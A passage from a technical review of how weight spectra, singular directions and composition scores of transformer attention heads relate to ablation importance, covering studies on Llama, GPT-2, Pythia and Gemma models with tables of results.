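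The second row of the table is harder to explain, because random directions shouldn't be able to substitute for learned ones. This edit also deletes the top learned directions, but adding random ones in their place recovers 15.8 of the 22.8 points. Deletion might do much of its damage by making attention scores too small, so that the head spreads its attention too evenly, but restoring the norm didn't help. When Shihab and colleagues did this by enlarging the remaining directions, GSM8K accuracy was 31.9%, compared with 32.7% without rescaling. They take the remaining 7.0 points as evidence that orientation matters, since the edit preserves the energy and still does more damage than the random control. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why random directions recover so much of the accuracy.

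The measured damage also depends heavily on the test. Deleting the top query and key directions lowered the GSM8K score by 25.1 points but raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by only 0.10. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on a task that requires tracking who or what a word refers to, but by only 1.9 points on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. A researcher who measured only perplexity might have concluded that these directions hardly mattered.

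The query and key matrices affect attention only through their product, so their separate top directions may not be the right ones to delete. Shihab and colleagues therefore also searched for edits of the same rank and energy that came closer to deleting the product's top directions. The share of the resulting change within those directions rose from about half to about three quarters, and average scores fell by a further 2.6 to 3.2 points. This supports computing singular directions from the product, although the further drop is small compared with the drop from the simpler edit.

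These experiments show that the top directions are involved in the model's behaviour. They also support a rough ranking by importance, since deleting the top 1% of directions does far more damage than deleting the bottom 1%. They don't show that a direction's singular value predicts how much damage removing it would do, or that a layer with more energy in its top directions matters more. Shihab and colleagues didn't estimate a correlation between energy and damage. They had one energy figure for each of four models, and reusing it across five tasks wouldn't have given them 20 independent observations.

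Their results for single layers show what a ranking would have to explain. All nine selected layers of Llama-3.1-8B satisfied the same rule based on their weights, yet editing them one at a time lowered GSM8K accuracy by very different amounts, listed here from largest to smallest:

| Layer | 20 | 22 | 18 | 24 | 16 | 21 | 19 | 23 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall (points) | 21.2 | 18.9 | 14.7 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 4.9 |

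Layer 20 matters about four times as much as layer 17. The nine single-layer effects add up to 99.5 points, but editing all the layers together caused a drop of only 34.3 points, so adding up even perfect single-layer predictions wouldn't give the joint effect.

No statistic of the spectrum alone can fully predict which components matter. Shihab and colleagues also permuted the singular vectors, which leaves the spectrum unchanged but alters which inputs each singular value amplifies. This can damage the model. Two matrices with identical norms, stable ranks, participation ratios and power-law exponents can therefore behave very differently.

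### The smallest singular values

A threshold at the upper edge of the random range groups the singular values within the range with those below it. A square matrix has no singular values below the range, because the range starts at zero. In a rectangular matrix, however, every singular value starts well above zero, and training can shrink some of them below the range's lower edge.

Staats and colleagues found unusually small singular values in several types of rectangular matrix. To test whether these values were related to the data, they ran text through the models and found the main directions in which each layer's inputs varied. They then measured the cosine similarity between each of a matrix's input directions and the closest of these main directions. In one feed-forward matrix of BERT, the similarity exceeded 0.5 for input directions with the largest and smallest singular values and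 was much lower for those in between. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04.

They then tested which singular values matter in Pythia, a small open language model with 410 million parameters. They ranked each matrix's singular values, divided them into ten equal groups, and zeroed one group at a time in all matrices of one type. For every type, removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most. But in the up and down matrices of the feed-forward layers, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing groups from the middle.

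The removal formula shows how this can happen. In a random matrix with four times as many rows as columns, the smallest singular value is about a third of the largest, so its direction has about a ninth of the energy. Removing that direction changes the output more than removing the top one if the input's second moment is more than about nine times as large along it as along the top direction. A smaller ratio is enough when the comparison is with a direction in the middle of the spectrum. In a square random matrix, the smallest singular values are so close to zero that no realistic input would be large enough along their directions to compensate.

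This may help explain why LLaMA-3-8B collapsed. Staats and colleagues found unusually small singular values in the key and value matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model, and the input directions of these values overlapped with common activation directions. Removing randomly chosen singular values from below the upper threshold would delete some of these small ones. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, which would require removing only the values below the lower edge and comparing the damage with that from removing the same number within the range.

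Small singular values aren't important everywhere. When Shihab and colleagues deleted the bottom half of the query and key directions in selected layers of Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K accuracy went from 57.8% to 57.9%. They edited each head separately in a few layers, whereas Staats and colleagues edited whole matrices throughout the model. The type of matrix probably matters too, since small singular values in Pythia had their clearest effects in the feed-forward layers.

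### Fine-tuning and LASER

Earlier studies disagreed about whether small singular values are useful. A 2022 study of model compression found that they were essential. LASER, a method that Sharma, Ash and Misra introduced in 2023, deletes the directions with smaller singular values from selected layers. According to Shihab and colleagues, this can improve performance on certain factual and reasoning tasks.

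A component has negative importance if removing it improves the score. The squared change in a matrix's output can't be negative, so we can't use it to tell whether a deletion will help or hurt. That depends on whether the change moves the final answer towards the correct one, which we can't determine from the singular value or the size of the input.

Staats and colleagues attribute the disagreement to fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a specific task. The compression study fine-tuned its models before deleting anything, while the LASER study did no additional fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues tested this explanation with BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy stayed within the normal variation between five training runs when they deleted the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, but fell sharply when they did so afterward. According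 to the published abstract, after fine-tuning the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum.

They conclude that fine-tuning stores important information in the small singular values. But the order of deletion and fine-tuning also determines whether the model can recover. A model that loses some directions before fine-tuning can learn to do without them, whereas one that loses them afterward gets no further training, so the same pattern could appear even if fine-tuning had stored nothing special in those directions. A fairer test would delete groups of singular values with equal energy after fine-tuning and measure whether the group with the smallest values had become more important, relative to the others, than it was before fine-tuning.

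Staats and colleagues also warn that deleting small singular values could remove a model's alignment, the training that makes it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Their experiment tested question answering, so this remains a hypothesis. LASER's results may also differ because it chose which layers to change, while Staats and colleagues deleted values from nearly every matrix in BERT.

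Fine-tuning may change a direction's importance without making its singular value large, so a ranking based on weight statistics that worked on the original model would have to be tested again on the fine-tuned one.

### When singular directions match features

If each singular direction corresponded to something the model represents, such as a grammatical role or a topic, researchers would have a good reason to ablate these directions rather than others. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) studies when this correspondence holds. The paper defines a "feature" as a direction in the model's vectors that consistently represents one concept and has a function in the model.

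Features can't be observed directly in a real model, so Franco and colleagues built a small model where they can be. Each token is a sum of features, and the model learns both the feature directions and a QK operator $\Omega$. It has to reconstruct the features from each token and attend to tokens that contain particular features. In the simplest case, there are 20 features in 10 dimensions, and the head should attend whenever the query token contains feature $w_0$ and the key token contains feature $w_1$.

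After training, $\Omega$ had one large singular value. Its left singular vector pointed along $w_0$ and its right singular vector along $w_1$. The head needs $w_0^{\top}\Omega w_1$ to be large and the scores for other features to be small, so training turns $\Omega w_1$ towards $w_0$ and $\Omega^{\top} w_0$ towards $w_1$. Applying both maps in turn then returns a multiple of the original vector:

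$$\Omega^{\top}\Omega\, w_1 \approx \alpha\, w_1.$$

That is the defining property of a right singular vector. Franco and colleagues prove that the match is exact for a single pair of features when the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate when they overlap only slightly.

Several pairs can match singular vectors only if their features are nearly perpendicular, because singular vectors are always perpendicular to one another. In a larger model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to recognise 20 pairs. The features it used became perpendicular to one another during training, and all of them matched singular vectors. The pairs' target contributions to the attention score ranged from 26 down to 7, and the singular values followed the same order. It helped that the targets were all different, because equal singular values would have left the choice of singular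 vectors arbitrary.

In this model, a singular value measures how much a pair of features raises the attention score when both are present, which is close to measuring the pair's importance. But all features in the model occur equally often, unlike those in real text. Suppose one pair adds 6 to the score and occurs in 1% of token pairs, while another adds 3 and occurs in 50%. Their average squared contributions are $36 \times 0.01 = 0.36$ and $9 \times 0.5 = 4.5$. By this measure, the pair with the smaller singular value contributes more than ten times as much, although the other may be vital in the few sentences where it occurs.

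A head that responds to more features than it has dimensions also can't give each feature its own singular direction, and Franco and colleagues mostly study heads that respond to fewer. Their evidence for real models is indirect. If features match singular directions, only a few directions should account for a head's attention to a particular token, and they report this pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia.

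Franco and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Ahmad and colleagues, who found that one head can carry out several independent computations, and that intervening on individual singular directions can switch these computations on or off. A single importance score for the whole head would combine them. To find out which directions a task needs, a researcher can give each direction a multiplier between 0 and 1, then fit the multipliers so that as many as possible fall to zero while the model's answers stay the same. The directions come from the weights, but fitting the multipliers requires prompts and repeated model runs. The fitted multipliers are therefore another measure of behavioural importance, and a researcher could test whether the singular values predict them.

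## Spectra of attention heads: predicting role and predicting importance

Most ablation studies remove whole attention heads, and most weight-based analyses give each head a single number. Some of these numbers indicate what a head does, but its importance is harder to predict because two heads can do the same job while the model depends on only one of them.

### Copying and the OV operator

The best-known success uses eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a square matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ that $M$ only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, where the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Unlike singular values, eigenvalues can be negative or complex. A real eigenvalue links a direction to itself, whereas a singular value's input and output directions may be quite different.

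Elhage and colleagues used this property to detect copying in small models without feed-forward layers. They combined each head's OV operator with the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into scores for the next token. The combined matrix shows how attending to any token changes the score of every token in the vocabulary. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to a certain mixture of tokens raises the scores of those same tokens. The usual summary is

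$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|},$$

which runs from −1 to +1. Eigenvalues of 3, 2 and −1 give 4/6, or about 0.67, and a large random matrix typically gives a value near 0. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, 10 were clearly copying by this measure, which agreed with direct inspection of the matrices. In small attention-only models, the ratio also correlates well with a copying score based on what the heads do on sample text.

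The ratio can still be wrong about individual tokens. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 2 and 1, so the ratio is 1, its highest possible value. But attending to the second token raises the first token's score by 3 and lowers the second token's score by 1, which makes the second token less likely. Elhage and colleagues warned that such cases exist, and treated the ratio as strong evidence of copying rather than proof.

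The ratio doesn't measure a head's importance, because it doesn't depend on scale. Multiplying a head's OV operator by 0.001 leaves the ratio unchanged, although the head then writes almost nothing.

### Proposals to classify heads by their spectra

Researchers have since tried to infer heads' roles from the QK operator too. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) analyzes a model with one layer and two heads. It interprets a QK eigenvalue of about −17.5 as a sign that one head strongly suppresses attention to certain tokens, and uses the OV eigenvalues to label the other a copying head.

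Larger models have too many heads to interpret one by one. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, describes Darveshi's finding that the spectra of QK operators in the Qwen3 models closely follow a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two parameters. Darveshi clustered heads by the shape of this curve, but left it to later work to determine whether heads in the same cluster have similar functions. If they do, ablating one head would help researchers decide which others to test next.

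*B01 — SVD / Spectral Analysis*, a guide to checking claims about circuits (groups of components that carry out a task together), makes the stronger prediction that the heads a circuit depends on will have spectrally distinct weights, such as a few singular values much larger than the rest. The reasoning is that a head that performs one simple operation needs only one or two directions. However, a head could matter because it performs many operations, which the guide associates with a flatter spectrum. A head could also perform one simple operation that the model hardly uses. The guide acknowledges that a concentrated spectrum doesn't establish that a head is necessary, and that a causal test is needed.

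### The two parts of the QK operator

Li ran such a test with a statistic that singular values can't provide. Any QK operator $M$ is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

$$M_S = \tfrac12(M + M^{\top}), \qquad M_A = \tfrac12(M - M^{\top}).$$

Swapping the query token and the key token leaves the symmetric part's contribution to the score unchanged and reverses the sign of the antisymmetric part's contribution. For example,

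$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A query along the first axis and a key along the second have a score of 2, while the reverse pairing has a score of 0. The symmetric part contributes 1 to both scores, and the antisymmetric part adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second.

The squared Frobenius norms of the two parts always add up to that of $M$, as *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) proves. Here they are 4 and 2, which add up to 6. The antisymmetric fraction is

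$$f = \frac{\|M_A\|_F}{\|M\|_F},$$

or $\sqrt{2/6} \approx 0.58$ in the example. It is 0 for a purely symmetric operator and 1 for a purely antisymmetric one.

Transposing $M$ swaps the roles of query and key but leaves the singular values unchanged. Norms, stable ranks and power-law exponents therefore can't be used to tell which way a head's attention runs. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) proves a similar limit for statistics of attention matrices. The antisymmetric fraction measures how much the direction matters, but it doesn't identify the direction, since it is also the same for $M$ and $M^{\top}$.

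A fraction of 0.6 is lower than chance. In a large random matrix, the two parts have nearly equal energy, so the fraction is about $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.707$. Li calculated a baseline for each head of GPT-2 small by keeping its singular values and randomising its singular directions. The baseline was again 0.707, and 140 of the 144 heads differed from it by more than two standard deviations.

Other features of the spectrum can look meaningful when the architecture forces them. According to O'Desky, Migliarini found that 33 of the 64 largest eigenvalues of one GPT-2 head's symmetric part were negative, and suggested that this explained why the head suppressed certain tokens. O'Desky then examined 9,512 heads in 14 models, and in every one exactly half of the symmetric part's nonzero eigenvalues were negative. The simplest case shows why. If a head has one dimension, with query vector $q$ and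 key vector $k$, its symmetric part has two nonzero eigenvalues:

$$\lambda_{\pm} = \tfrac12\big(q^{\top}k \pm \|q\|\,\|k\|\big).$$

Since $q^{\top}k$ can't exceed $\|q\|\,\|k\|$ in absolute value, one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative unless the two vectors are parallel. For example, $q = (1, 0)$ and $k = (0.8, 0.6)$ give eigenvalues of 0.9 and −0.1. O'Desky proves that larger heads also have equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues under a mild condition. The number of negative eigenvalues therefore can't distinguish one head from another, though the eigenvalues' sizes can.

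### What the fraction reveals about roles

Li compared the statistics with scores for three types of head. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. Duplicate-token heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. Induction heads find an earlier copy and attend to the token that came after it, which lets the model continue a repeated sequence. Li also computed a QK version of the copying statistic: the share of the eigenvalues' total size that comes from positive ones. These are the Spearman correlations across the heads of GPT-2 small:

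| Statistic | Previous-token score | Duplicate-token score | Induction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric fraction | +0.47 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| Positive eigenvalue share | −0.63 | +0.59 | +0.57 |

Neither statistic correlated significantly with copying, which depends on the OV operator.

Li predicted that induction heads would have high antisymmetric fractions because they attend in a specific direction, but their fractions were low. This is because a previous-token head in an earlier layer writes each token's predecessor into the residual stream, so the induction head only has to match the current token with an identical one, which is a symmetric operation. The weights support this explanation. For all three induction heads that Li tested in GPT-2 small, the known previous-token head ranked first on a statistic that measures how strongly one head reads another's output.

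These correlations are too large to be chance, but they may partly reflect differences between the first layer and the others, since most of the heads with very low antisymmetric fractions are in the first layer.

### Which heads need their antisymmetric part

To measure importance, Li replaced one head's QK operator with either its symmetric or its antisymmetric part. The head still attends to tokens using the remaining part, and its OV operator still writes to the stream. The results therefore show how much the model depends on each part of the QK operator, but not how much it depends on the whole head.

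On ordinary text, removing the symmetric part from each head in turn raised the loss by a total of 2.60, compared with 0.39 for the antisymmetric part. However, the two removals weren't matched for energy, and in a head with a fraction below 0.707, the symmetric part is the larger of the two.

Removing the antisymmetric part of any single head raised the loss on ordinary text by no more than 0.02. On repeated random sequences, however, removing it from head 5.1 (layer 5, head 1), an induction head, raised the loss from 0.21 to 1.77. The next-largest increase, about 0.1, came from head 4.11, a previous-token head. For two other well-known induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, the increase was only about 0.03.

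None of Li's statistics predicted the damage from removing the antisymmetric part. The statistics included the antisymmetric fraction, two measures based on complex eigenvalues, and the norm of the antisymmetric part, and none had a correlation with the damage above about 0.1 in magnitude. In a regression, the antisymmetric fraction explained 0.1% of the variance in damage.

Rank correlation is a crude measure here, because it gives the order of nearly 140 barely affected heads far more weight than the position of the two that matter. But the antisymmetric fraction probably wouldn't have identified those two heads either. Induction heads tend to have low fractions, so a researcher who checked heads from the highest fraction to the lowest would probably have reached head 5.1 late.

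Each of these statistics also describes only one head, while induction requires at least two. Statistics that combine the weights of several heads may be better predictors. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), the alignment between the output of a known pair of heads and the query weights of ten later heads correlates at +0.818 with the measured coupling.

### How models encode position

The spectral signature of a role also depends on how the model represents position. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's vector. ALiBi lowers the attention score in proportion to the distance between two tokens. Llama-3-8B and the Pythia models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys.

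Li looked for this difference in the complex eigenvalues of $M$, which arise when a matrix rotates vectors as well as stretching them. The measure is the rotational share,

$$D = \frac{\sum_i |\mathrm{Im}\,\lambda_i|}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}.$$

The earlier example, with rows $(1, 2)$ and $(0, 1)$, has an antisymmetric fraction of 0.58 but a rotational share of 0, because both eigenvalues equal 1. A matrix with rows $(1, 2)$ and $(-2, 1)$ has eigenvalues $1 \pm 2i$, and both measures equal 0.89.

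In each of seven models, Li took the five heads with the strongest previous-token attention and ranked their rotational shares among those of all the model's heads. A percentile of 0.21 means that 21% of heads had a lower share.

| Model | Position method | Correlation of antisymmetric fraction with previous-token attention | Median percentile of top five heads by rotational share |
|---|---|---|---|
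| GPT-2 small | Learned vectors | +0.47 | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned vectors | +0.08 | 0.23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned vectors | +0.35 | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | +0.13 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE | +0.57 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE | +0.31 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE | +0.32 | 0.79 |

The last column perfectly separates the RoPE models from the others. With seven models, this would happen by chance 1 time in 35, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The separation also fits the mechanism, since a model with learned position vectors can attend to the previous token by matching neighbouring vectors, while a RoPE model can do it by rotation.

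A search for heads with high rotational shares would therefore find the strongest previous-token heads in Llama-3-8B but miss them in GPT-2 small. The miss can't be predicted from the overall correlation in GPT-2 small. Rotational share and previous-token attention correlate at +0.29 across all 144 heads, but the five strongest previous-token heads have unusually low shares.

In the RoPE models, the previous-token heads also resemble random matrices more than other heads do. Their rotational shares are around 0.61, the value for a random operator, while the median head's share has fallen to between 0.40 and 0.45. A researcher who treated distance from the random baseline as a sign of learning or importance would rank these heads near the bottom.

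Li then tested the rotation itself. RoPE splits a head's dimensions into pairs, each of which rotates at its own rate $\theta$. For tokens a distance $\Delta$ apart, each pair adds $a\cos(\Delta\theta) + b\sin(\Delta\theta)$ to the score, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the two tokens. The cosine is the same for $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$, so only the sine term can distinguish a token before the current one from a token after it. Li removed the sine terms from every head in turn and measured the loss on repeated sequences. The head with the largest effect in each model was:

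| Model | Head | Rank by previous-token attention | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 5.2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Role therefore predicted the single most important head well, but Li identified roles from where heads attended, which requires running the model. Role predicted the importance of the other heads poorly, since the remaining strong previous-token heads had almost no effect. Other heads may have compensated for these heads, or these heads may have served some other purpose. In Llama-3-8B, the head with the strongest previous-token attention is in the first layer, which Li considers too early to supply the induction heads.

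### Training and forced alternatives

If the signature appeared before the behaviour, it could at least predict which heads would come to matter. Li checked this in 22 saved versions of Pythia-410m and of the smaller Pythia-160m, spanning all of training. All heads began at the random baseline. Between steps 512 and 1,000, the head that became the previous-token head increased its attention to the preceding token from 0.37 to 0.95 in both models. Over the same steps, it rose from the bottom 4% of heads to the top 10% on a weight statistic that measures how much a head's RoPE component depends on direction. Neither change clearly came first, and Li couldn't reliably identify the future previous-token head from its spectrum before the jump.

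The contrast with other heads developed much later. The median rotational share fell from 0.61 to 0.395 in one model and to 0.453 in the other over the next hundredfold increase in training data. Li concludes that the finished model's spectrum is a trace left by a function that had already formed.

Li also tested whether a model needs the signature. Small two-layer models learned a task that requires induction, while a penalty pushed either the antisymmetric part or the direction-dependent RoPE component towards zero. Each setting had five training runs.

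| Position method | Penalised component | Time for the induction circuit to form, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | Antisymmetric part | 2.9 times |
| RoPE | Antisymmetric part | 1.7 times |
| RoPE | Direction-dependent component | 1.4 times |

Every model eventually performed as well as it would have without the penalty, and each one developed strong previous-token and induction heads. With the antisymmetric penalty, the antisymmetric fraction ended at about 0.005. Heads with the same role can therefore have completely different spectral signatures, at least in models this small. The delays suggest that the usual signatures recur because training finds those solutions sooner.

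This experiment also shows why ablation scores need careful interpretation. Removing the antisymmetric part of head 5.1 from a trained GPT-2 does serious damage because the rest of the model developed around it. That doesn't mean a model needs such a part to continue repeated sequences.

### Removing whole heads from Gemma 4 31B

In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) removed whole heads and compared the damage with a weight norm. Bektursun froze layer 26 of Gemma 4 31B, an open language model from Google, and trained a small interface around it to perform a simulated robot-manipulation task. The system succeeded in 63.3% of trials. Zeroing the layer's 32 heads one at a time lowered the success rate by 25.9 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 20.4 points across heads.

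Bektursun then tried to explain the differences with a regression on four properties of each head:

| Property | Source | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the head's output weights | Weights | 0.75 |
| Attention to matching words in English sentences | Model runs | 0.08 |
| Average size of the head's output | Model runs | 0.18 |
| Variability of the head's output | Model runs | 0.32 |

Together the four predictors explained 15% of the variance across the 32 heads, and none was statistically significant. Four columns of random numbers would explain about 13% on average (4/31), so the regression is hardly better than chance.

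Measurement noise probably isn't the main reason. With 30 trials per head, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 8 points, far less than the 20.4 that Bektursun observed. That gives the scores a reliability of roughly 0.8, high enough for a good predictor to correlate clearly with them. Still, 32 heads are too few to rule out a modest correlation with norm.

The regression on all 32 heads is better evidence than a comparison of one extreme head, head 28, with three similar heads, which Bektursun takes as evidence that the norm partly predicts importance. Removing head 28 lowered success by 53.3 points. Removing each of the three heads with the most similar output norms lowered it by 45.6 points on average, compared with only 18.9 for the three heads with the most similar output sizes. But two of the three norm-matched heads caused drops of 60.0 and 56.7 points, so the third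 caused a drop of only about 20. Heads with similar norms therefore differed threefold in importance.

High scores on the word-matching measure were enriched among important heads across six layers, but the measure didn't help rank the heads within one of those layers. Bektursun also ablated all 192 heads in layers 24 to 29 on four tasks that involved patterns of bits. Four of the five heads whose ablation did the most damage were among the 38 that attended most to matching words. After allowing for alternative measures and cut-offs, Bektursun estimates the probability of this coincidence at 0.013. Within layer 26, on the robot task, heads that attended more to matching words mattered less ($p = 0.039$). The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different tasks and different groups of heads.

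The regression covers one layer on one unusual task. Bektursun also computed singular values for each head but didn't compare them with the ablation damage, so the study can't show whether a statistic of the spectrum would have predicted the damage better than the norm did.

### A ranking that looks unrelated to importance

Thornton (2026), in *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, describes a ranking of heads as orthogonal to ablation importance, with no overlap between the two top-20 lists. This may sound like strong evidence that a head's mathematical structure has nothing to do with its importance. However, the ranking doesn't come from the weights. Thornton runs the model on four texts, averages each head's attention matrix, and makes the average symmetric to get a matrix $R$. The score depends on the commutator

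$$[\pi, R] = \pi R - R\pi,$$

where $\pi$ shifts every position by the same amount, with positions at the end wrapping round to the start. If attention depends only on the distance between tokens, the shift changes nothing and the commutator is zero. Thornton averages the commutator's size over the possible shifts and divides by the value for a random matrix. Heads below 0.5 count as positional.

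The score therefore depends on the sample text. Across five choices of text and sequence length, the number of positional heads in GPT-2 small ranged from three to seven, although the strongest head always qualified.

Across all 144 heads, the score has a Spearman correlation of −0.402 with the rise in perplexity after zero ablation, so more positional heads tend to matter more. The top-20 comparison sets the most positional heads against the most dispensable ones, so this correlation makes the two lists less likely to overlap. Thornton gives the overlap expected by chance as 20.8%, but two random sets of 20 heads out of 144 share 13.9% of their heads on average and none about 4% of the time.

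Depth may again explain some of the correlation. The positional heads in GPT-2 small are all in the first five layers, and four of the five heads that mattered most for copying in Huang's study were in the first two layers.

Thornton gave the seven positional heads fixed attention patterns that depend only on distance. This raised perplexity by 2.5%, and most of the increase came from one borderline head. Ablating positional heads did almost as much damage on average as ablating the heads that Thornton classifies as attending by content (2.75% and 2.89%). A positional head can therefore be easy to replace even if deleting it does harm, because the fixed pattern preserves its function.

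## Coupling between components computed from weights

A head's importance also depends on the components around it, so researchers have compared the weights of a component that writes to the residual stream with those of a later component that reads from it. If the earlier component writes in directions that the later one reads, the earlier one's output can affect what the later one computes.

### The composition score

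Elhage and colleagues introduced the usual measure. Let $W$ be the matrix through which the writer adds to the stream, and $R$ the matrix through which the reader takes from it. The composition score is

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}.$$

For two heads, $W$ is the earlier head's OV operator. $R$ is the later head's QK operator if the signal enters through its keys, the transpose of that operator if it enters through its queries, and its OV operator if it enters through its values. Each pair of heads therefore has three scores.

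*The Communication Map of a Transformer* rewrites the score to show what it measures. Let $p_k$ be the share of the reader's energy in its $k$-th input direction, $q_\ell$ the share of the writer's energy in its $\ell$-th output direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ the angle between the two. Then

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}.$$

$C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines, and it is high when the writer's strongest directions are also the reader's strongest. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the reader has 90% of its energy along the first axis and 10% along the second. A writer with the same split gives $C^2 = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$, and one with the opposite split gives $C^2 = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$.

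Under random orientation, the weighted average has an expected value of $1/d$ in a stream with $d$ dimensions, whatever the singular values are. The squared cosines between a unit vector and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, and a random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so each squared cosine averages $1/d$. In the example the expected value is 0.5, halfway between the two results. In GPT-2 small it is 1/768, which corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036.

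Like the eigenvalue ratio for copying, the score doesn't depend on scale, so it measures alignment rather than strength. A reader that reads all directions equally always scores exactly at chance, even though it receives everything the writer writes.

### A census of connections

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* computes this score for every pair of a writer and a later reader in seven models, including neurons and the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. GPT-2 small has 633 million such pairs, nearly all of them pairs of neurons, and scoring them all takes 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

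The spread of scores around $1/d$ expected by chance depends on the singular values, so the paper derives an exact standard deviation for each pair. On the key side in GPT-2 small, 55% of head pairs scored more than two standard deviations above chance and 34% more than two below. On the value side, 65% of pairs were below. In an untrained model of the same shape, only about 2% of pairs scored that far above chance and about 2% that far below. Training clearly creates alignment, but so many pairs differ from chance that this difference can't identify which ones matter.

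The paper therefore chooses which connections to draw with an empirical null, which compares each pair of heads with other trained pairs of the same type and the same number of layers apart. It subtracts the group's median from each pair's score and divides the result by a measure of spread based on the median distance from that median, which a few extreme pairs can't inflate. After a standard correction for testing many pairs at once, 1,051 of 28,512 head connections remain, with a nominal false discovery rate of at most 5%. A false discovery here is a connection whose score belongs to the bulk of its group, so the rate doesn't measure how many of the 1,051 connections the model uses. Using ordinary means and standard deviations instead of these median-based estimates would remove 61% of the connections.

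For two neurons, the score is the absolute cosine between one neuron's output direction and the other's input direction. GPT-2 small has 78,861 pairs that score above 0.23, while chance would produce fewer than one. The 2,066 pairs that score 0.5 or above also tended to be active together on ordinary text, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This suggests that the alignment is related to how the model uses the neurons, although two neurons can be active together without either influencing the other.

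### Recovering and ablating the induction heads

An induction head relies on an earlier previous-token head, so a good map should connect the two. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11, the known previous-token head, had the highest key-side score of all earlier heads for each of the five induction heads. Li found the same for three induction heads with a related statistic. This ranking uses only weights, but the paper identified the induction heads from their attention on repeated sequences, so someone with only the weights wouldn't know which heads were induction heads to check.

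In the same paper, a standard clustering algorithm run on the selected connections sorted 133 of the 144 heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads. If the induction heads were scattered at random among the 133, all five would land in the same community about 1 time in 440.

The ablation test used 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The intact model's loss was 12.61 nats on the first copy and 0.21 on the second, so its gain from copying was 12.40 nats. The paper then mean-ablated various sets of heads and compared each with a control, the median of five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

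| Ablated heads | Number | Copying gain destroyed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Community without these six | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Community without the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The contrast in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because this community was chosen for ablation on the grounds that it contained the induction heads, which account for 60.8% of the gain on their own. A stricter control would have ablated those five heads along with 25 random ones. The result for the community's other 25 heads is better evidence. None had been identified as induction heads, but removing them destroyed 72.9% of the gain, compared with 3.5% for the most harmful of the five matched random sets. Copying therefore depended on these heads, which the weights had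 linked to the induction heads.

However, it depends on them only as a group. Removing head 4.11 alone reduced the gain by 1.9%. Removing the other 24 reduced it by 13.5%, which is within the range for the random sets, one of which reduced it by 36.1%. Removing all 25 reduced it by far more than the sum of the two effects, presumably because some of the 24 can compensate for the loss of head 4.11. In a study that ablated heads one at a time, head 4.11 would therefore look nearly unimportant, even though it has the strongest coupling into every induction head.

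The paper repeated the test on five more models. The layer-matched controls again have the same number of heads in each layer as the community where possible, and the size-matched controls come from anywhere outside it. The GPT-2 small controls differ slightly from those above because the paper drew new random sets.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Community without them | Whole community | Layer-matched control | Size-matched control |
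|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
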